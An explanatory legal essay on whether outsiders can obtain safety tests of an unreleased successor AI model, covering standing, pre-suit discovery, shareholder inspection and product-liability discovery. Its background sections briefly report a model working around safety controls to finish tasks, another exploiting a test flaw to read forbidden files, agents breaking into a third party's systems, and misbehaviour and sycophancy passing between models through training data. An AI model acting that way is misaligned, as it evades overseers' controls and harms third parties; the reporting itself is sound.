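# Rights of outsiders to information about a new AI model before it causes harm

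## Who asks for information about a new model, and what they ask for

A successor model is a newer AI model that replaces or follows one its developer has already released. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of examples, and their developers release successors every few months. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from Claude's developer Anthropic, is dated June 9, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. By November 10, Fable 5.2 was in the news, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers its release.

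People outside an AI company usually don't learn its test results until release day, if they learn them at all. Some want information pre-harm, meaning before the new model has injured anyone, even if an earlier model has. They may want the safety tests, details of the training, or the model itself. They might get these through a lawsuit before any injury, evidence-gathering in a case about an older model, a law requiring developers to publish, a regulator's powers, or an independent audit. Each route is open to different people and leads to different material, so it helps to know first what a developer has on file.

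### What each stage of development leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap and repeat. In the first, staff and contractors collect, clean and filter text, images and other material, and the record of this stage is a list of what went in. Outsiders see a less detailed version of that list. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It doesn't name the private datasets it got from third parties, and describes them as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

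During pre-training, the developer runs this material through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is a network of simple units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. When the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the weights. The final weights are the trained model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, so a request for weights is a much bigger request than one for a document. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

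Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little of the behaviour that users know from a chatbot. The developer adds that behaviour in post-training, by training the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). It alternates between training and testing until the results are satisfactory, creating many versions of the model. Anthropic, for example, saves "snapshots" along the way and also keeps a version with no safeguards. Each test score applies to one of these versions. An outsider who asks for "the safety tests of the new model" some weeks before launch may therefore get results for a version that customers will never use, and the developer may truthfully reply that the final version has no results yet.

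Safety testing produces scores, test questions, transcripts of the model's answers and a rubric for grading them. The scores alone can be hard to interpret, as a set of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1 shows. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of the conversations, give or take 14 points. Mythos 5, a predecessor with looser safeguards, did so in 54%, also give or take 14, so the two figures don't show whether the newer model is better. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on Claude's own website, Fable 5.1 reached 94%, compared with 100% for Fable 5.

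Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found patterns that the percentages alone would not have shown. The newer model was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It also tended to implicitly validate self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic changed the website's instructions before launch, which partly corrected this.

The developer's staff use the test results to write a risk assessment, a reasoned judgement on whether the model is safe enough to use. These judgements can change. For Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

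A developer can also use a model inside the company before selling it. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests (tests of whether a model stays within what its users and developer intend) before staff could use it, and then restricted internal use for a time. Developers record incidents during this kind of use. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls to finish a task. An outside testing partner separately saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into a third party's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal use as the area where outsiders know least.

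Developers publish a system card when they release a model, and they may revise it later. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and revised some of its health results on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test.

### Why a successor matters before it has hurt anyone

Suppose an earlier model has injured someone but its successor has not. No one can sue for compensation over the successor yet, but it may still have the feature that caused the injury. This can happen in a few ways.

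A new model can descend directly from an older one. Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it further, without repeating the pre-training, so the new weights are an altered copy of the old ones.

A new model may also inherit traits from older models through its training data. OpenAI states that Astra is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", but also that it made synthetic training data for Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and that it may train on people's ChatGPT conversations. Data from an older model can pass on more than its visible content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, wrote only sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those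 numbers picked up the trait. The traits were simple and the mechanism is unclear, as Nature Asia noted in its summary, so the experiment does not establish that something as complicated as a bad way of talking to suicidal users would be passed on this way.

Research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, is closer to the complaints people make about chatbots. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces one source of sycophancy to a common post-training method, in which unwanted behaviour passes from teacher models to the model being trained.

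Two models can also share a fault because their developer built them the same way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 saved versions from five model families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model did. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) follows 741 saved versions of 30 families and finds that models with similar average scores gave way on different questions, so averages can mislead. That pattern formed mostly in post-training. Both studies used open models, whose intermediate versions anyone can download, but outsiders cannot do the same for ChatGPT or Claude.

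However, a new version can differ greatly from the old one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect. The tests were new, and OpenAI wrote and ran them itself, but a change of that size in seven weeks makes it unsafe to assume that a successor shares its predecessor's faults. It is just as unsafe to assume that it doesn't. Outsiders need the successor's own records to find out whether the two models are alike, but they may have to show that the models are alike to get those records.

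### Four kinds of recipient

How much of a record a developer will part with depends heavily on who is to receive it.

**The public** may read, repeat and use anything a developer publishes, and nobody can take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* criticizes how little developers disclose, but accepts that they sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, because the questions can end up in training data and later models then score well from having seen the answers. OpenAI suspected this had happened with a public cybersecurity benchmark on which Astra scored 100%, and built a private one from newer material.

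**A regulator** is a public body or official with legal power to apply rules to companies. In the United States it may be a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. A regulator can read material that others cannot, and can act on it by investigating, suing or seeking a penalty. The public may learn of the action without ever seeing the documents.

**A confidential auditor.** An auditor is an independent party who uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and its compliance with a standard. An evaluator has the narrower job of testing a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisation METR acted as evaluators when they tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, as Help Net Security reported. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see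 much more, including training processes, governance records and the inside of the model, and to interview staff. The company's board and some regulators would get the full report, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Several contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which assess models, so the proposal would bring their field more work. Their account of current practice is still measured. Illinois has an audit law, but developers typically grant deep access by private contract, on terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and whether anything gets published.

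**An opposing litigant** is the other side in a lawsuit, such as the families in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Litigants can get information through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel documents, data and testimony from the other. One side sends requests, the other complies or objects, and a judge rules on any disputes they can't resolve. The judge can also issue a protective order limiting who may see the evidence and what they may do with it, so a family could obtain a developer's test results but be barred from showing them to anyone outside the case.

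### A right to demand, and a choice to share

None of these four recipients necessarily has a right to information. They have such a right if they can get a court or an agency to make the developer hand the information over, or to punish the developer for refusing. Developers voluntarily disclosed much of what outsiders now know about unreleased models.

OpenAI told the US government about its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before the launch in June 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes this as part of OpenAI's "ongoing engagement" and says the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. Two days before Astra came out, OpenAI published a long account of the model's dangers and safeguards, but held back the fuller test results until launch. Both disclosures were useful, but OpenAI chose their timing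 and contents, and neither gave outsiders a claim to the rest of the information.

Documents often mix required and voluntary disclosures. Anthropic says its internal compliance framework is how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it engages outside testers under that framework. The same system card also covers subjects well beyond safety law, such as the model's scores on office work. A reader cannot easily tell which pages the developer had to write. The difference matters because the developer can drop a voluntary chapter from the next card without breaking any law.

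### Model A and Model B

An invented case helps compare the routes. A US company offers a chatbot that runs on Model A. The company is a frontier developer, which in US state laws means a company that trains AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A user who was already having suicidal thoughts talked with Model A for months and was then injured. The user's family has sued the company, saying that the model's replies deepened those thoughts, which the company denies.

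Model B will replace Model A in six weeks. Employees already use it. The company has run self-harm tests on several snapshots of B, has compared some of the results with A's, and has a draft risk assessment. It made part of B's training data with Model A. It plans to publish a system card on release day and nothing before then. Model B has injured no one. Five parties want its safety tests now:

- The injured user's family wants to know whether B still has the fault that they allege in A, and whether the company has known how to fix it.
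- A subscriber who pays for the chatbot, and has come to no harm, will be talking to B in six weeks and wants to know what the company found.
- A safety charity wants to read the tests, have its own experts check them and warn the public if the results are bad.
- An auditor, whom the company has hired, wants the transcripts and direct access to B as well as the scores, and has agreed to keep them confidential.
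- The state attorney general has received complaints about A and wants to decide, before release, whether to do anything about B.

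## Going to court before anyone is hurt

A person who wants a US federal court to order a company to open its files must bring a case and have standing, which takes more than an interest in reading them. The rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) sets out its three parts. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must probably have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

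The family in the invented case can meet all three requirements for standing over Model A. Physical injury is a concrete harm, the family blames the company's chatbot for it, and money can compensate for it. But a plaintiff needs standing separately for each claim and each form of relief, so the family's standing to seek money over Model A doesn't give it standing to seek an order about Model B. *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) is the classic example. Police had choked a man during a traffic stop. He could sue for damages, but he couldn't get an order against future chokeholds because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again.

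The remedy is also awkward for Model B. An order that delays the release or makes the company fix the fault would directly prevent an injury. If the order only requires the company to disclose test results, it prevents an injury only when the person who reads them acts on them, for example by cancelling a subscription.

### How likely a future injury has to be

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "imminent". The U.S. Supreme Court read it strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations had sued to stop the government using a new surveillance law. They regularly talked with people abroad whom the government might well be watching, and they argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept those conversations. Five of the nine justices held that this wasn't enough, because a threatened injury must be "certainly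 impending".

The majority counted five things that would all have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose this law over its other surveillance powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting communications, and catch a conversation in which the plaintiffs took part. The subscriber's fear of Model B also depends on five things. The snapshots must have the fault, the final version must keep it, the website's standing instructions must fail to correct it, the subscriber must get into the kind of conversation that brings it out, and the replies must then harm the subscriber. The third condition is a real obstacle, given how much Anthropic's instructions improved Fable 5.1's scores on self-harm.

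Two further holdings in *Clapper* make it harder to sue without documents. The plaintiffs had taken costly steps to avoid being overheard, and the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending. The Court also called "puzzling" a suggestion, made at oral argument, that the government could tell the judge privately whether it was listening, since plaintiffs must prove their standing and the government has no duty to disprove it. Part of the reasoning was specific to espionage, because a terrorist could sue to learn whether he was under surveillance. That concern doesn't apply to tests of how a chatbot talks to suicidal users. But every plaintiff must prove standing, so the subscriber can't demand B's tests to prove that they are alarming.

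In a footnote to the same opinion, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, although these plaintiffs fell short of that as well. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court said that meeting either test was enough. An anti-abortion group wanted to accuse politicians of supporting taxpayer-funded abortion, and Ohio made certain false statements about candidates a crime. The group had standing to challenge the law before any prosecution because it planned to repeat the accusation, a state panel had already found probable cause against it once, and such complaints were common in Ohio.

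Past events made the future threat credible in that case, which is encouraging for someone who can point to injuries from Model A. But the group knew what it was going to say and which law it would be accused of breaking, and courts tend to be generous when a threat of prosecution might silence speech. The subscriber doesn't know what Model B will say or whether it will harm them.

Sand argues in *Standing Uncertainty* that courts should read "substantial risk" in terms of expected value, weighing the probability of a harm together with its size. This would help people who fear an unlikely but very large harm, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe could count for more than an even chance of a nuisance. It would also be a big change, because judges would have to put numbers on both probability and size at the start of a case, when the developer holds most of the evidence about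 either.

*TransUnion* drew a line between being harmed and being at risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had compared people's first and last names with a Treasury list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had flagged thousands of innocent people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal law that requires reasonable procedures to keep credit files accurate. The Court held that 1,853 of them had standing because TransUnion had sent their flagged reports to businesses. The flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's own files. The Court compared those flags to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer, and held that these people did not have standing.

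The 6,332 argued that they had at least been at risk. The Court answered that risk alone doesn't support a claim for damages, though it can support a request for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. It left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could itself count as an injury. So the subscriber can't sue for damages over Model B, and can at most ask for an order to prevent harm. The unreleased model is similar to the letter in the drawer, except that the company plans to release it in six weeks.

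### When the missing information is the injury

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid having to predict harm by suing over the missing information. Two older Supreme Court cases established that being denied information one is legally entitled to is itself a harm, known as informational injury.

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), advocacy groups wanted access to the meetings and records of an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on candidates for judge. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opens the records of many advisory bodies to the public. The Supreme Court held that being refused access under the Act was enough of an injury to sue, just as people suing under the Freedom of Information Act need to show only that they asked for records and didn't get them. The groups still lost, because the Court decided that the Act didn't cover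 this committee.

*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) went further. Some voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, was legally a "political committee" and so had to publish its donors and spending. The Commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint. The Court held that the voters had standing, even though millions of others lacked the same information. Its reason was that the information would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, AIPAC had to publish it.

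In both cases a statute gave the plaintiffs a claim to the information. Without such a statute, a company doesn't owe outsiders the information. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't create a claim against a company, because it covers records held by federal agencies, and it exempts confidential business information. If a developer briefs an agency before a launch, as OpenAI briefed the government about GPT-5.6, a charity can request the agency's records of the briefing, but that exemption will probably come up. No federal statute entitles the public to a private developer's unreleased safety tests. The state AI laws require some publication but mostly leave enforcement to officials.

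Congress cannot fix this simply by letting everyone sue. In *TransUnion* the Court gave the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine. Even if Congress gave both the landowner and an unaffected person in Hawaii a right to sue, only the landowner could sue in federal court. The class had also complained that TransUnion sent them required information in the wrong format, but the Court found that only Ramirez had standing on those claims. It distinguished *Public Citizen* and *Akins*, which concerned laws that entitle the whole public to information, and noted that the class had not shown that the faulty mailings harmed them.

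Consequences would be easy to show for AI tests, because the subscriber would stop using Model B or keep a vulnerable relative away from it. Users would be in a fairly strong position if a statute gave them a right to the tests. If it instead told developers to file the tests with an agency and let any citizen sue over a missed deadline, users would be closer to the position of the plaintiff in Hawaii.

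### What state courts add

Article III binds only federal courts, and each state decides who may sue in its own. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, suggested that the company might gain little from its victory, because state courts could still hear the claims that federal courts now had to refuse.

Whether a state court will hear a suit before anyone is hurt depends on the state and the statute. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her son's thumbprint without the written consent required by state law, although she alleged no further harm. A California appeals court was stricter in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022). It ruled that a man could not sue his employer over a background-check form that allegedly broke the federal credit-reporting law at issue in *TransUnion*, because the form hadn't hurt him. California's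 broad law against unfair business practices also requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

California courts, however, will act on a threat, so a plaintiff can ask for an injunction before the harm happens. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The stronger the showing on one, the less the plaintiff needs on the other. This standard is easier to meet than "certainly impending", but the plaintiff still needs a legal claim, and a family can't bring a product liability claim over a model that has injured nobody.

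### Asking for evidence before there is a lawsuit

Some courts order pre-suit discovery, which is disclosure or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Most versions are of limited use to outsiders because they assume that the person asking already knows what the claim is.

Rule 27 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a person ask a court to record testimony that might otherwise be lost, for instance because a witness is dying. The petitioner must swear that they expect to be a party to a federal lawsuit but can't yet bring it. They must also name the expected opponents and the witnesses, and say what they expect the testimony to show. The judge grants the request if recording the testimony may prevent "a failure or delay of justice", and can also order people to produce documents.

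Petitioners can't use Rule 27 to find out whether they have a claim. In a 1997 Alabama case, *In re Ford*, a woman wanted to question a sheriff to learn who had shot and killed her father. The judge refused because the rule preserves evidence the petitioner already knows about, and she was trying to discover new evidence. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the statute on preserving testimony also forbids using the procedure to learn whether a claim exists or whom to sue.

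Texas has the most permissive rule. Under its Rule 202, a person may ask to question a witness under oath either for a lawsuit they anticipate or "to investigate a potential claim or suit". For an investigation, the judge must find that the likely benefit outweighs the burden and expense. The person doesn't need to have a claim yet, but two Texas Supreme Court decisions make the rule hard to use for someone worried about Model B. *In re Doe* (2014) requires the Texas court to have jurisdiction over the potential defendant, which is hard to establish over a California company whose model nobody in Texas has used. *In re DePinho* (2016) bars the use of Rule 202 to investigate a claim that isn't ripe, meaning one that depends on events that may never happen, as a claim for injury from an unreleased model does. The rule also mentions only depositions, and Texas appeals courts have disagreed about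 whether it lets a judge order documents produced with them.

New York's rule, CPLR 3102(c), allows disclosure before a lawsuit "to aid in bringing an action" or to preserve information, but only by court order. Judges require the person asking to show facts that already amount to a good claim, and then allow what they need to write the complaint or identify the defendant. The fashion model Liskula Cohen used the rule in 2009 to make Google identify an anonymous blogger who had insulted her. She could already show the insults and needed only the blogger's name. The subscriber knows which company to sue but cannot show that it has done anything wrong.

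### What a shareholder can inspect

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders, unlike customers, may inspect a company's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, including OpenAI Group PBC, which now runs OpenAI's business.

Investigating possible wrongdoing by management is a proper purpose, but the stockholder needs more than suspicion. They must show a "credible basis" for inferring that wrongdoing may have occurred, which the Delaware Supreme Court described in *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006) as the lowest possible burden of proof. They don't need a claim that would win. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020), stockholders of a drug distributor sought records about its handling of opioids, relying largely on existing lawsuits and government investigations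 against the company, and the court ordered inspection. By the same reasoning, the family's lawsuit over Model A and the complaints to the attorney general could help a stockholder who wants to know whether directors ignored a known fault when they approved Model B.

Until 2025, stockholders could sometimes get emails too. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed access to emails because the company had done the relevant business informally by email. Delaware's 2025 amendments narrowed this access. They define "books and records" as a list of mostly formal papers, such as board and committee minutes, the materials given to directors for their decisions, and recent financial statements. Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything beyond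 the list, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The company may also impose reasonable restrictions on how the records are used and shared.

A stockholder might therefore see the slides that persuaded a board to approve Model B, if the board made that decision, but is unlikely to see the self-harm transcripts.

### Jane Doe's request in April 2026

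A recent case shows how quickly a court can order disclosure when the danger is specific. On April 9, 2026, a woman under the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint drafted by her law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. In August 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, but the company soon restored it. Doe learned this because he copied her on his emails to OpenAI. She reported him that November, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him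 incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release in April because of a procedural failure by the state.

Doe therefore had a past injury and feared another. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the court to order OpenAI to cut off the man's access to its products, make sure he hadn't opened new accounts, and tell Doe if he tried to return. It also asked that OpenAI warn other potential victims and the police if it had reason to think him a threat, and that it preserve his complete chat logs and account records and give them to Doe. She also wanted faster discovery than usual, including OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and the decision to restore the account. OpenAI had agreed to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones, but not to the warnings or the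 disclosure.

On April 13, four days after Doe filed suit, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a May 6 hearing on a longer injunction. He also ordered it to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The reports of the hearing mention no order for the internal messages.

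The man had no part in the hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that a court raises a serious free speech problem when it cuts off someone's access without hearing him. OpenAI's lawyers raised a similar objection. The post also casts doubt on a piece of Doe's evidence. Her lawyers had cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning, but the man was obsessed with sleep apnoea, and the title probably refers to his theory that a mother's apnoea harms her baby. This is a reason to treat the limited information outsiders hold with care, and also a fairly good argument for letting Doe's lawyers read the logs.

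Several things made her request easier to grant than a request for Model B's tests. She could name the person she feared and quote his threats, and OpenAI's own system had once flagged him as dangerous. The request covered one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and concerned records of past conversations with an old model rather than tests of a later one. Her complaint also asks for broader measures at the end of the case: clear disclosure of the risks of psychological dependency and reinforced delusions, independent monitoring, and regular audits. Because those demands concern ChatGPT as a product, they could apply to whatever model it uses by then, but she would first have to win the case or secure them in a settlement.

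### The family, the subscriber and the charity

The family is best placed because it already has a lawsuit and so doesn't need pre-suit discovery. It can ask for Model B's tests as evidence about Model A, and whether it gets them depends on the scope of discovery in that case. An order about Model B itself is harder to get. If the injured user has stopped using chatbots, *Lyons* almost rules one out in federal court. If the user still has an account, is still unwell, and will be moved to Model B automatically in six weeks, the risk is much less speculative, especially since the company used Model A to make part of Model B's training data. A state judge might then order something on the scale of what Doe got, such as a block on that user's account. Ordering the company to hand over every self-harm test of an unreleased model would be a much bigger step when the company could protect this one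 user by blocking the account.

The subscriber has almost no legal options. They have no injury, so they can't seek damages, and their case for an injunction has the same weakness that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, because the harm they fear depends on a chain of uncertain events. They have no testimony to preserve under Rule 27, and they lack the ripe claim that Texas requires for discovery before a lawsuit and the meritorious claim that New York requires. They might do better by arguing that the company misled them into paying for the chatbot they use now, since losing money is a concrete injury. But that lawsuit would be about Model A, and Model B's tests would be only marginally relevant.

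The charity can't gain standing by spending money on the problem. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion said that they had spent heavily on studying and campaigning against the approval of an abortion drug. The Supreme Court held that this spending didn't give them standing. If the charity has members, it can sue on behalf of one who has standing, so it would need a member in the family's position rather than the subscriber's.

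A charity could also buy stock in the developer, if any is for sale, and ask for the board's papers, but a court might well ask why it wants them. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court, applying Delaware law, refused inspection to Charles Pillsbury, who had bought shares in Honeywell because he wanted the company to stop making bombs for the Vietnam War. The court didn't consider that a proper purpose for a stockholder. A charity with a credible basis for thinking that the directors had neglected a known danger would have a better argument, but the company could still insist that it keep the papers confidential, which would prevent it from using them to warn the public.

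## Discovery about later models in US product cases

To get records about Model B through discovery in its lawsuit over Model A, the injured user's family has to show that the records would help decide a dispute about Model A, but not that Model B will hurt anybody. The company will reply that Model B is a different product.

### What Rule 26 allows

In federal court, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side request any information relevant to a claim or defence, unless a privilege protects it, such as the one for confidential talks with a lawyer. The information doesn't have to be admissible at trial. The request must also be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the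 burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

Judge Brann's opinion in *Fassett v. Sears Holdings Corporation* (2017) illustrates the weighing. Daniel Fassett loosened the fuel cap of his riding lawnmower, and fuel sprayed over him and caught fire. He sued companies that made and sold the mower, and one of them brought the cap's manufacturer into the case. He then asked for records about other mowers and other caps. Brann observed that the manufacturers held nearly all the relevant records and that the Fassetts could hardly get them except through the court. The case raised no constitutional question, but it mattered gravely to the family, and the companies could easily produce files they kept electronically.

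An AI developer would do badly on most of the same points, because it has the money and the records and the injury is severe. Its better arguments are that Model B's records would settle little about Model A and that producing them is burdensome. Copying the files is cheap, but lawyers would have to spend time reviewing them, the files could expose users' conversations, and a rival or attacker might get hold of them. A protective order reduces the last two risks but doesn't remove them.

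### When another model is similar enough

Rule 26 doesn't mention other models of a product, so judges have worked out a test, usually called substantial similarity, for whether evidence about one model bears on a claim about another. In *Fine v. Facet Aerospace* (1990), which later judges often quote, a federal court in New York said that other models are relevant if they share with the one in the accident "those characteristics pertinent to the legal issues raised in the litigation". What is pertinent therefore depends on what the injured person alleges. Someone who claimed that three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles are inherently unstable got records on all of the manufacturer's models, and someone who blamed one spring got records on every vehicle with that spring.

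The plaintiff in *Fine* wanted records on other kinds of aircraft fuel tank, and lost because he offered nothing to show that they were real alternatives or potentially safer. A sworn statement from an engineer could have been enough, since he didn't need to prove his case at that stage.

In *Hofer v. Mack Trucks* (1992), Judge Larson, writing for a federal appeals court, confirmed that there is no fixed rule. Gaylon Hofer was asleep in the cab of a 1985 Mack truck when it rolled over and left him paraplegic. He believed that a toolbox had burst out of the storage compartment under the mattress, and he asked for records on two older truck models. Larson wrote that courts generally allow discovery of similar models, but look closely at the similarities and the reason for the request. Hofer's request failed because the older trucks were too different, his experts had already examined some,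 and he had no support for his theory that Mack had put money ahead of safety. Larson wrote that the request might have been justified if Hofer had alleged that Mack had notice of the defect, knew of a feasible alternative design, had failed to remove a defect that had occurred before, or had seen similar accidents.

In *Fassett*, Brann applied a sliding scale: the more another design resembles the one in the accident, the more information about it the injured person may see, and for more purposes. He ordered the cap manufacturer to produce test data on all four kinds of vented cap it made, because they did the same job, could go through the same tests and were interchangeable, and because the company's engineer had described how they worked. He allowed discovery of past accident claims only for the kind of cap on Fassett's mower, since every accident had its own circumstances. The mower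 manufacturer had to produce records on five similar mowers, rather than the hundred or so products the request might have covered. Other judges divide products even more finely. The Products Liability Law Reporter describes a case about seats in several generations of Honda Civic, in which the court refused design and crash-test records for the passenger seat and the right rear seat.

Most of these requests concerned older designs or ones sold alongside the product in the accident. Two rulings dealt with requests for information about something closer to a successor model. In *Cohalan v. Genie Industries* (2011), a man fell about twenty feet when a lift tipped over without its stabilising legs in place. He wanted records on Genie's other lifts, including a line with an interlock, a safety mechanism his lift lacked. Genie objected that the lifts differed in size, weight and materials. Magistrate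 Judge Francis ordered the company to produce the records, including those on the design changes behind the later models, because differences in stability were the issue in the case.

That ruling is weaker support than it looks. Francis had already decided that Genie had lost its right to object by replying more than four months late, so he didn't need to decide the question of similarity. He also applied an older wording of Rule 26. A 2015 amendment moved proportionality into the definition of what a party may ask for, and Brann's sliding scale is partly a response to that change.

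The other ruling concerned objects, so it is relevant to anyone who wants to test Model B directly. In *Electric Insurance Company v. BrassCraft Manufacturing Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2012), a plumbing fitting made by BrassCraft had failed and flooded a house. BrassCraft blamed two parts of a water line made by another company, LSP, and asked for a hundred of each part to test. LSP had discontinued that line but still used one of the parts, a nut, in newer ones. It said the nut had very probably changed because it now came from different suppliers, in China. The magistrate judge called this "rank speculation" and ordered LSP to provide the hundred nuts. She refused to order the current version of the other part, which contained a different brass, because BrassCraft had not shown with specific facts that the two versions were similar. BrassCraft was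 free to try again with better evidence.

Florida's courts briefly offered an easier test. A tyre had lost its tread on a pickup truck, killing two men, and one man's family wanted records on the manufacturer's other tyres. The trial judges allowed only records on tyres made to two specifications. In *Alvarez v. Cooper Tire & Rubber Company* (2010), Judge Farmer wrote for an appeals panel that this was too narrow, and that plaintiffs could get records on another product if it was "comparable in substance". The full court vacated that opinion a year later. Under Judge Warner's opinion in *Mario A. Alvarez v. Cooper Tire & Rubber Company* (2011), Florida plaintiffs must show substantial similarity even to get documents, and an appeals court will rarely overturn a trial judge who decides that they haven't.

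Warner acknowledged that other courts had allowed similar requests, and a judge in the same county had allowed more in a different case against Cooper. Two families with much the same evidence can therefore get different rulings. The expert evidence also mattered, because the company's expert described the differences between the tyres in far more detail than the family's expert described the similarities.

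### Why a case about Model A might need records on Model B

Besides showing that the models are similar, the family must connect the records to something it has to prove. Many states, for example, require proof that a safer design was feasible. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury may consider whether a safer design was possible. If Model B handles suicidal users well and is just as useful, the family will argue that Model A could have done the same.

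The company will answer that the better technique didn't exist when it built Model A. That can be a strong defence. Florida, for example, tells juries to consider the state of knowledge when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. But a developer runs its chatbot on its own computers, so unlike a lawnmower maker, it can change the product on any day after release. If the company already had a working fix during the months when the user talked with Model A, the family can argue that the fix was a design the company could have used at the time, whatever model it was meant for.

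The same point affects how far back and forward the family can ask. Brann counted the period for discovery from when the company made and sold the mower, not from the accident. A company that still offers Model A is still supplying the product.

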